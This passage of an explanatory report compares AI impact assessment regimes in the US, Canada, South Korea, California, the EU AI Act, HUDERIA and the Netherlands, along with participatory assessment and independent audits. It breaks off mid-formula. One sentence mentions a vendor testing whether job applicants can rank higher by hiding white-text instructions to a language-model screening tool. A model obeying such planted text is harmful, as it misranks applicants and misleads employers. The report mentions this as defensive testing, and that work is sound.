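South Korea applies the idea to companies, but much less strictly. Article 35 of the AI Basic Act calls on a company that offers a product or service using high-impact AI to make an effort to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released guidelines on AI impact assessment* records that the ministry published guidelines for these assessments on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. The guidelines can explain how to carry out an assessment, but they can't make it mandatory.

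The government uses its purchasing power to encourage impact assessments. Under the same article, public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have undergone one. If two vendors offer a welfare office similar software and only one has assessed its product, that vendor has an advantage, though the office can still buy the other product if it is cheaper or works better.

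This could produce a body of worked examples before the government decides whether to make assessments compulsory. But the incentive reaches only companies that sell to the state, so a vendor that sells hiring software to private employers gains nothing. The ministry's narrow reading of "high-impact" also means few products qualify for preference. Enforcement of the Act's firmer duties is also light during the grace period, and the US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry continues to emphasise "minimum regulation".

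### California's rules for businesses

California's privacy regulations, for example, require private businesses to conduct risk assessments if they use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. The board of the state's privacy agency adopted the regulations unanimously on 24 July 2025, according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* (2025). They took effect on 1 January 2026.

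A business must assess a new use before starting it. For uses that began before the rules took effect and continued afterward, it has until 31 December 2027. It must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

The assessment's contents resemble the American federal list, with more emphasis on personal data. The business states a specific purpose, since "improving our services" is too vague. It describes the data, the logic of the technology and how it will use the output, then sets out the benefits, the possible harms to consumers and the safeguards. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing if the privacy risks outweigh the benefits. The business weighs these itself, and someone with the authority to decide on the use has to approve the result.

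The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. People could therefore dispute the recruiter's role, as in the earlier hiring example.

From April 2028, businesses submit a yearly summary of these assessments to the state, including the number of assessments and an executive's statement, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried them out. Businesses don't publish the full assessments, but they must hand them over within 30 days if the privacy agency or the attorney general demands them. A rejected applicant can't demand them. The perjury penalty gives the executive's signature more weight than in the other three systems, but the executive vouches more that the assessments were done than that they were done well.

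### The four systems side by side

These rules apply to different kinds of organisations, so a government can't simply pick the best row. A Canadian department can order its staff to publish a form, but a company may have trade secrets that publication would reveal to competitors.

| System | Who writes the assessment | Who reviews it | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
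| US federal agencies | The agency | A colleague who took no part in development | Agency officials, and OMB on request | The agency must stop using the AI function, unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applies |
| Canadian federal departments | The department | From Level II, one or more experts it selects | Anyone, although the peer review may appear only as a summary | The Treasury Board decides on the consequences |
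| Companies in Korea | The company, if it chooses to | No compulsory outside reviewer | No general duty to publish | It loses an advantage in sales to public bodies |
| Businesses in California | The business | No compulsory outside reviewer | The state gets a yearly summary, and the full text on request | The state can investigate and seek fines |

The argument that a public record makes organisations answerable fits Canada best. Under the US federal and California rules, outsiders mostly can't read the record, so accountability depends on whether OMB or the privacy agency asks for it. The American duty to stop using a system is clearer than anything in the Canadian text, but outsiders would find it hard to notice a breach. A stronger scheme would publish the assessment with the reviewer's comments and make the system's continued use depend on both. Neither set of rules prevents this, except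 through the existing exceptions for security and confidential data in both countries.

All four have difficulty with vendors, because the organisation that answers the questions often bought the system and may know little about how the developer trained it. Contract terms such as Canada's access rights help, but a small agency with one data analyst may not be able to use them, in which case its answers about the training data will repeat the vendor's marketing material.

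The four systems also prescribe questions without setting a general maximum error rate or a permitted gap between groups. An official at the benefits agency could report the doubled rate accurately, read the reviewer's objection, sign and carry on, as long as the gap broke no other law. Supporters can reply that this is how it should be. They can argue that whether honest people in group B should put up with extra checks so that the agency catches more fraud is a political choice, and that a named official has now made it. That is a good reply where the public can find out who signed and read the objection. A limit would still have been better for the 570 people waiting for their money.

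## The case for product-style conformity assessment

EU product law requires a lift's brakes to hold. The manufacturer has to show that they do before selling the lift, and can't instead describe a weakness on a form and have a manager sign it. Authorities can also order dangerous lifts off the market. Advocates of product-style assessment want the same for AI systems that can do comparable damage. Under such a rule, the official at the benefits agency could not simply accept the doubled rate for group B, because the model would have to meet a requirement before anyone used it.

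The case for product-style assessment starts from the fact that most people can't check a product for themselves. An elevator passenger doesn't inspect the cable, and a job applicant can't inspect the software that ranks her application. Many buyers would also struggle to check what they buy. A hospital could test a triage tool on its own old records, but a small clinic may have neither the records nor a statistician. If 200 hospitals buy the tool, one thorough check at the manufacturer protects the patients of all of them.

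The manufacturer also knows the training data and can change the design, whereas Canada's questionnaire relies on what the purchasing department knows. Common requirements also protect careful companies from being undercut by competitors that skip the tests. Tests before sale never catch everything, so product law adds monitoring, incident reports and recalls.

### From design to incident report

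The EU's AI Act applies this approach to high-risk systems, including the hiring tool from the earlier example. The duties for such tools begin on 2 December 2027 under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The technical requirements are in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked.

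Risk management continues while the tool is in use. The vendor lists foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer never opening a file below the top 40. It must design these risks out as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give employers the information they need. It tests the tool against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

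The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The vendor also has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, such as those the model may have learned from past hiring decisions.

The technical documentation must be detailed enough for an authority to check compliance, and the vendor must keep it for ten years. The tool must also log events automatically so that someone can later trace what it did. The vendor has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which may be too short for an applicant who learns about the ranking only during a lawsuit.

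To allow human oversight, the vendor has to design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, and override it. A screen that shows 40 names and hides the other 360 would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The tool also has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the vendor states its accuracy figures in the instructions. If the tool uses a language model, the vendor might test whether applicants can reach the top of the list by hiding instructions to the model in white text.

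The vendor also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, changes and incidents, and people responsible for each. This resembles the management system in ISO/IEC 42001, but the law makes it compulsory.

The vendor then carries out the conformity assessment. For a hiring tool, the Act prescribes a procedure called internal control. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance. It also adds the CE marking (in digital form for software) and registers itself and the tool in an EU database.

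After the launch, the vendor has to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs for its customers. Until the 2026 amendments, the Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Employers have duties as well: they must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and tell the vendor about risks. (Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, which the next section covers.)

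The vendor must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. The vendor generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Serious incidents include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination by the tool. If the tool doesn't comply, the vendor has to correct it, disable it or take it off the market. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

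This part of the system works better for lifts than for hiring tools, because everybody notices when a lift falls. A job applicant, like the claimants in the benefits example, can't see the results for her group, and employers hold most of the data the vendor would need to find a gap between groups.

### Who does the checking

Many people believe that the Act requires an outside audit of every high-risk system. In fact, providers of most Annex III systems check their own work, as the hiring vendor did. The rules are in Article 43, which SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) reproduces in its original version:

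| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as those for hiring, credit and public benefits | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, whichever the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems for which standards are missing, or whose provider applied them only in part | A notified body |
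| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |

Under *Article 43* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the market surveillance authority replaces the notified body when a biometric system that needs an outside check is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions. The 2026 amendments confirm that the outside check is narrow, because they list codes for the types of AI that notified bodies can assess and only three are for Annex III systems: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

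The hospital's triage tool belongs in the bottom row if it counts as a medical device, which it probably does. Emergency triage is also on the Annex III list, but the amendments give the product's procedure priority in such cases. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers that add AI to a product keep this option only if they also apply standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements.

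The choice of assessor determines how much outside scrutiny a system must get before launch. A notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, can get access to the training and test data, and runs its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. Under internal control, nobody outside the provider has to do any of this before launch. If these rules had applied to Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model, the city would have carried out the assessment itself, as the provider.

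Defenders of internal control can point out that much of product law relies on it. Manufacturers of most toys assess their own products, and the EU reserves outside checks for cases where an error would do the most damage. An authority can demand the documentation at any time and punish a false declaration. But a toy manufacturer can look up how small a part has to be before a toddler could choke on it, while nobody has published a harmonised standard on bias that the hiring vendor could use to determine how large a gap between men and women is too large.

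### Harmonised standards

An engineer can't test whether accuracy is "appropriate" without knowing what the word means for a given product. The EU leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, though they can rebut this presumption with evidence. Providers may show compliance in another way, but then they have more to prove.

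As of late 2026, providers can rely on one such standard. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one. They adopted EN 18286, on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

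EN 18286 supports Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. The hiring vendor can use the standard to show that its procedures are adequate, but gets no presumption of conformity for its data, its accuracy or the recruiter's ability to override the ranking. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is therefore too strong.

In July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the draft standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as out for public consultation. Consultations on the bias and data quality drafts were expected in September. In October, the Parliament's timeline still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development. If the duties applied today, all providers of biometric systems would need a notified body, unless the Commission issued its own specifications.

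To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC adopted measures in October 2025 that let a small group finish the most delayed drafts and allow a draft that does well in the consultation to skip the formal vote. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version of the standard. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "an exceptional and temporary measure". The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee feared it would undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Providers could get a presumption of conformity from a standard whose faults reviewers have already pointed out.

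It also matters who sits on the committee, because a standard on bias would settle questions that are partly political. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency of the process. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026), but she asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Industry has not written the standards alone, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

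### What changed in 2026

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Because standards and national authorities were both late, legislators moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but the legislators preferred fixed dates. Paul, Weiss points out that the duties will therefore apply whether or not the standards are ready.

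Systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. If the hiring vendor sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new employers without taking on those duties, while a competitor that launches a month later has to comply from the start. The exemption spares companies from reworking old products, but it also gives the first vendor a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would reduce bias. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

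Several other amendments affect assessments:

- Machinery is now outside most of the Act. The Commission has to add corresponding AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.
- For other regulated products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where a product's own law already protects people at least as well as the Act. Manufacturers can then skip the duplicate requirements.
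- Notified bodies for products can assess the AI in those products if an authority has already checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin.
- The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of these needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, but delegates the work to a notified body at the provider's expense.
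- More companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies have to accept. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new category of "small mid-caps" takes in firms with fewer than 750 employees, within certain financial limits.
- A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system can face a fine if it doesn't agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. This should help providers that depend on someone else's model, though the Act exempts most free and open-source components.

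### Whether fairness can be tested like a cable

A cable's breaking load is a single number, and a laboratory result holds in any building. Fairness has several definitions, as the DWP and Amsterdam tests showed, and the result can depend on the customer. Suppose the hiring vendor tests its tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally good qualifications. The tool gives each a score, and employers choose the score above which a recruiter reads the file:

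| Cut-off score | Men above it | Women above it | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |

An employer that sets the cut-off at 60 reads nearly half the files and sees a modest difference between the rates at which women and men get through. An employer that sets it at 80 reads 8% of the files, and women get through at 0.6 times the rate of men. Both use the same version of the software, so a certificate that simply called it "fair" would be wrong for one of them.

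Supporters of the product approach can reasonably reply that a lift also behaves differently with four people in it than with forty, so engineers state a maximum load and test the lift accordingly. The vendor could likewise test a range of cut-offs, find the highest one at which the ratio stays acceptable, and have the software refuse anything above it. The Act already requires vendors to set thresholds before testing, and employers must follow the vendor's instructions.

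Measuring fairness also takes data that companies often lack. The vendor can usually find out applicants' sex and age, but ethnicity, religion and health are "special categories" of personal data, which EU law protects strictly. DWP had the same difficulty with most protected characteristics. Under the amended Act, providers and deployers may use special-category data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would suffice. They must limit reuse and access, delete the data afterwards, and not share it with other parties. Taken literally, the ban on sharing would prevent an employer from sending applicants' ethnicity to the vendor, which must look for bias, and might keep an outside tester from repeating the calculation.

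Any limit is a value judgement, as critics can point out, and a minimum ratio of 0.8 is no more scientific than one of 0.9. But product regulators make such judgements all the time, for instance when they decide which side effects are tolerable in a medicine. Measurement helps them see what they are deciding about, though they still have to make the decision themselves.

The greater difficulty is that, for AI, nobody has yet decided how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The Act sets no maximum, and the bias standard may prescribe how to measure a gap without limiting it. Until someone sets a limit, even a vendor whose system carries a CE marking chooses its own threshold and checks itself against it, much as the second hospital did.

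The product approach is therefore most convincing for requirements such as logging, cybersecurity and the error rate of a triage tool, where a tester can count failures and most people agree on what a failure is. For fairness, it can require a company to measure and document differences between groups, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 binds only companies that adopt it. Legislators could go further and set limits for a few well-understood uses, such as the first hospital's maximum error rate for every language group.

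## The case for assessments built around rights and affected people

The first hospital set a separate error limit for each language group because somebody on its team had noted how many patients need an interpreter, but none of those patients took part in the assessment. Advocates of rights-based assessment think people's protection should not depend on whether a team happens to ask the right question. They argue that those who build or buy a system decide which harms count, unless the people exposed to the harms have a say.

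Advocates also object to treating a breach of rights as a harm that savings can offset. European human rights law lets governments restrict most rights, including privacy, but only with a legal basis, for a legitimate aim, and as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the benefits agency's model discriminated unlawfully against group B, saving ten times as much money would not make the discrimination lawful. An assessment that combines savings and needless checks in a single total can therefore lead to the wrong decision even if every number in it is correct.

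### Who decides what counts as an impact

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues made the best-known theoretical argument for this view in a 2021 paper on algorithmic impact assessments. They distinguish harms, which people suffer, from impacts, which assessors construct so that they have something to measure and assign responsibility for. As Iga Kozlowska summarises it in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), the paper argues that impacts are only proxies for harms, so assessors have to bring them as close to the real harms as they can. It also argues that a forum must have the power to make developers change a system.

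DWP's median extra wait of one day for legitimate claimants is such a proxy. Up to half of them may have waited longer, and the figure doesn't measure what anyone went without in the meantime. The department could measure days because its records included dates, but a claimant involved in the assessment might have asked it to count missed rent payments instead.

It also matters which affected people take part in an assessment. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites an experiment in which demographic groups judged the same AI responses differently. Men, for instance, rated them as less toxic than women did. A majority vote would have hidden that difference, so the paper recommends preserving disagreement where appropriate.

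*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes what the forum could look like. Developers would submit their assessments to a government agency, which could order public consultation, require changes to a system's design or use, and publish parts of the documentation. US agencies already have to consider public feedback on high-impact systems, but the agency that runs the system decides what to do with that feedback.

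### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Most duties for high-risk systems under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act fall on the provider, but Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system from the Annex III list. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A city that buys the hiring tool from the earlier example must therefore do an assessment, while a private employer with the same tool usually doesn't have to.

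The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, in light of the provider's information
- how it will carry out human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure

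The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, but must update anything that has changed. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results on a standard template. The authority doesn't have to approve the results before the deployer starts using the system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database.

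The list is modest for a duty named after fundamental rights. It contains no explicit test of whether the system is necessary or proportionate, and the article does not require the deployer to speak to anyone affected. Only the Act's preamble mentions this, as something deployers could do.

Legislators made the duty somewhat lighter in 2026. The law firm Freshfields explains that under the earlier text, a deployer that had already done a data protection impact assessment had to complement it with a fundamental rights impact assessment. An August 2026 copy of the text, *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems*, lets deployers refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or paste them in. This saves some duplication, but deployers will not learn whether a tool ranks women lower from a section on the lawful handling of applicants' data.

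The EU's AI Office has to supply the template. Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a software vendor's guide written after the amendments, describes it as still in development. Deployers have until December 2027. In the meantime, they can use academic proposals, such as the elements for a model template in Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

### HUDERIA

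The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, offers a fuller method. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is guidance for governments and companies on assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The guidance is voluntary, even for states that join the organisation's AI treaty.

HUDERIA has four parts. Assessors first study a system's context and possible effects, and screen out low-risk systems that need no further work. They may then consult the people affected. Next, they assess each risk in detail, and finally they plan how to deal with it. The plan follows an order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier situation or, if nothing else works, compensate them.

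The first part includes questions about whether to use AI at all, called "zero questions". Assessors consider, for example, whether an existing process would solve the problem better and whether the effects would be fair across groups. Amsterdam would have had to compare the Smart Check model with its caseworkers before building it.

To judge how severe a harm is, assessors look at three things and estimate its probability separately:

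| Variable | What assessors estimate | The fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is, especially for vulnerable people | A late payment is an annoyance for some claimants and a missed rent payment for others |
| Scope | How many people it affects, for how long, and what share of each group | 570 honest claimants, who make up 5% of group A and 10% of group B |
| Reversibility | How much effort it would take to restore people to their earlier situation | The agency can pay late benefits in full, but can't easily undo an eviction |

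The share of each group matters because counts alone (380 people in group A and 190 in group B) would make group A's problem look bigger.

HUDERIA contains no formula for combining the variables, and a careless formula can rank minor harms above grave ones. Suppose 565 of the 570 people wait a few days without serious harm, while five lose their homes. An agency that gave each wait 1 point and each eviction 100 would score the waits at 565 and the evictions at 500, and would deal with the waits first. The Council of Europe suggests that a method consider grave effects on a few people as well as slight effects on many, which is a reason to assess them separately.

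The method is less strict about rights than its purpose suggests. Assessors can conclude that a system is incompatible with human rights and stop there, but they also weigh its benefits against its risks, much as US agencies do. Consultation is optional, and the project team or the authorities choose its form. The April 2026 edition did not yet include the detailed materials on whom to consult and how.

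### The Dutch assessment

Researchers at Utrecht University wrote a human rights and algorithms impact assessment for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. It is a set of questions for a government team to discuss before it builds or buys an algorithm. The first three parts cover why the team wants the algorithm, what data and type of model it will use, and how staff will use the output. Citizens' panels and interest groups can take part in the discussion.

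The fourth part deals with fundamental rights. The team identifies the rights that the algorithm affects and any specific laws that protect them, then judges how serious the interference is. It then considers whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less harmful way exists, and whether the aim justifies the remaining harm. European courts reason in a similar way, and this approach can lead to a different decision from a cost calculation.

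Suppose that removing one input, the number of recent address changes, would reduce the frauds the benefits agency's model catches from 570 to 540 and the people in group B it wrongly flags from 190 (10%) to 114 (6%). At the earlier $50 a check and $400 saved per fraud, the agency would gain $164,300 instead of $171,000. On cost alone it should keep the input, which is worth $6,700. Under the Dutch questions it would have to explain why it needs to check another 76 honest people in group B, which would be difficult when a less harmful model achieves nearly the same result.

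In 2022 the lower house of the Dutch parliament called for mandatory rights-based assessments before the government uses algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Amsterdam had listed such an assessment for Smart Check in its register, but the model's bias still returned in the pilot. An assessment's questions can improve a team's reasoning, but the answers depend on what the team knows at the time.

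### Patients on the panel

The most detailed plan for participation comes from the UK. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute, designed an assessment for companies and researchers who wanted to train AI on a planned national collection of NHS scans. According to techUK's *Event round-up*, the work included twenty interviews with stakeholders. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) describes seven steps:

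1. The applicants spend three to five hours on a questionnaire about the best and worst outcomes of their project and who could suffer harm.
2. A data access committee rejects incomplete or unacceptable applications.
3. Eight to twelve patients and members of the public discuss the project at a workshop, with its developers there to answer questions. They come from a paid panel of 25 to 30 people, chosen to include groups that such exercises often leave out.
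4. The applicants revise their assessment.
5. The committee decides whether they get the data. At least two of its eleven members represent patients.
6. The NHS publishes the assessment.
7. The applicants revise it when the project changes.

In an earlier version, the applicants organised the workshops themselves. The institute dropped this because small firms lacked the money and contacts. One interviewee wondered why patients would want to talk to a small company. Applicants would also have had a reason to play down criticism, which the institute calls "participation washing". In the final version, an NHS rapporteur writes an account of the workshop, the panellists check it, and the committee receives it with the applicants' revised assessment. If the two differ significantly, the committee can send the applicants back or refuse access.

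The institute stresses that it designed the process but did not test it. The NHS began a trial in spring 2022, according to Ipsos' *NHS AI Lab Dialogue* (2022). NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI* now describes the wider programme as completed but gives no results from the trial, so it is unclear how often a workshop changed a project or led to an applicant being denied the data.

Other attempts have been small. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 people from a single conference examined four invented cases of AI harming queer communities. The participants identified harms, but they had technical backgrounds, and there was no conventional audit for comparison. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and do not conclude that participation finds more than a technical audit would. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center*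 (2025) describes a working group of 30 at Lausanne University Hospital that ranked possible uses of language models by their impact and perceived safety. The group included patient advocates as well as doctors, lawyers and IT staff, but an average ranking can't show whether the advocates' views made any difference.

### What visa applicants could learn in Canada

Canada publishes its assessments, so people affected by a federal system can at least read about it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this helps people who apply to visit the country. The immigration department uses a model to sort their applications by complexity. The model can approve applicants' eligibility in straightforward cases, but only officers can refuse anyone.

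The researchers analysed the department's completed questionnaire and a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body. They also collected 3,227 posts from June 2021 to September 2025 in five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics. Three topics were specifically about visitor visas and covered about 160 posts (5%). The researchers read those posts closely and compared applicants' concerns with the official documents.

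A patient reader can learn a fair amount from the documents. The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, as transparent. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain. Officers do not see the model's rules or its analysis of a case.

The documents were much less useful to someone preparing an application. Only nine of the 65 risk questions require a long written answer. The questionnaire gives little detail on which facts the model uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects waiting times. It mentions bias tests and other checks, but repeatedly notes that the material is not public. The department consulted academics, the privacy commissioner and immigration lawyers, among others.

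So applicants compared their experiences. One post described how an officer had refused the writer's friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others asked whether a US visa would speed up processing, or tried to predict their own wait from other people's. One noted that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later.

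The department had rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues conclude that such assessments neglect the harm of waiting, and that the documents make the system understandable to auditors rather than applicants. They also find that applicants worry about how nationality affects their treatment, although the documents describe the same procedure for everyone.

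The study has limits. The researchers do not treat Reddit users as representative, and they did not ask applicants whether they had read the assessment. Much of what frustrated people did not come from the model. For example, an officer decided that C$1,500 was too little, and even a perfect description of the decision tree would not have explained why. But this supports part of the argument for participation, because an applicant involved at the design stage would probably have asked about refusals and waiting times, whoever was responsible for them.

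### Objections to participation

Critics call participation slow. Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan, workshops would be quarterly, so an applicant might wait up to three months, about as long as a Canadian peer review can take. The workload for panellists is a bigger problem. With 20 applications a year and ten people at each workshop, each member of a panel of 25 to 30 would have to attend about seven or eight workshops a year. The institute suggests that similar projects could share a workshop. It is wary of selecting only the riskiest projects at the start, because an inexperienced committee would tend to pick projects whose dangers are already well known.

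Small panels are also unrepresentative. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) accepts this and recommends hour-long workshops with about 30 people chosen for their different roles. This is reasonable if the aim is to discover harms, because a single patient who knows that the interpreters leave at ten can reveal that problem. A random sample could be worse, since if a group makes up 2% of patients, ten people picked at random have only an 18% chance of including any of its members.

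Ten people can't speak for everyone on choices between harms, such as how many needless checks to accept to catch one more case of fraud. Surveys suit these choices better, although respondents can't question a developer. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), members of the public proposed responses to AI harms in one survey and ranked them in another, and the researchers used a language model to turn the results into one-page guides for policymakers.

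The hardest objection to answer is that organisations can ignore what participants tell them. Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to Smart Check, but the city went ahead with the pilot. The Ada Lovelace Institute admits that its own workshops do not guarantee change. Its answer is to give the panel's account to a committee that can withhold the data, a stronger safeguard than Article 27 or HUDERIA offers. Organisations could also be required to publish a reply to each concern. Without such measures, an organisation can take up participants' time and report that it consulted them without considering what they said.

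Giving the panel the final decision would create another problem, because participation and rights can conflict. In the benefits example, four-fifths of the claimants belong to group A, and a panel with the same makeup might accept more checks on group B. Affected people should be able to raise harms and get an answer, but not to override other people's rights by vote.

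## The case for independent third-party audits

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check without having access to its code. Advocates of independent audits want auditors who have access to the inner workings of such systems, the skills to judge them, and nothing to gain from a good result.

The case for independent audits begins with the pressures inside an organisation. The people who build a system share assumptions about it and have a launch date to meet, and members of a close team may keep their doubts to themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on AI companies' safety teams to narrow their reviews or approve a system early.

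One argument for independent audits comes from aviation. The US regulator let Boeing certify more and more of its own work, including 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Boeing employees who acted as the regulator's representatives knew the aircraft far better than an outsider would, but in internal surveys 39% perceived undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

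Even an honest organisation has trouble proving its honesty. If the hiring vendor spends months testing its tool for bias, a competitor that tests for only an afternoon can publish the same claim, and employers can't tell which to believe. Publishing all the evidence would not fully solve this, because some of it would help attackers or competitors and much of it makes sense only to specialists. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that every customer can use.

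An outside auditor can also choose the tests. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

### What independence requires

An auditor from another organisation can still depend on the company it examines. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review is the lowest grade, followed by review by a second team under the same managers, and then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest grade goes to an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, and that has an enforceable right of access. In most third-party audits of algorithms today, the audited organisation pays, as Amsterdam paid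 Deloitte. Certification bodies and notified bodies also charge the companies they examine.

The energy company Enron is the classic example of what can go wrong when an auditor isn't independent. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. An auditor who objected to Enron's accounts risked losing the firm both fees, and the firm was auditing work that its own consultants had helped design.

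Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep consulting strictly separate from auditing and to avoid depending on any one client for much of their revenue. An auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's result. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between auditors and developers should observe a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

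An auditor also needs freedom to report what it finds. Developers and outside evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some developers do not name their evaluators. Under the proposal, the developer could correct factual errors in a draft but not control the conclusions. Its board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

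Auditors need legal protection because a company whose share price falls after a bad report might sue them. Researchers who test a product without a contract also risk losing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" for people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. The protection has to be narrow, because if the law excused both the developer and a careless auditor, the people they harmed would have nobody to sue.

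Finally, someone has to check the auditors. An accreditation body could test their skills, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials. Without such a body, a hospital that wants to buy an audited triage tool has to judge both the tool and its auditor.

Auditors that are themselves AI systems raise a separate problem. They may come from a different company but run on the same underlying model as the system they check, and so have the same blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes this with the probability that each system misses a fault, p_A and p_B, and the correlation ρ between their misses. By the standard formula, the probability that both miss it is

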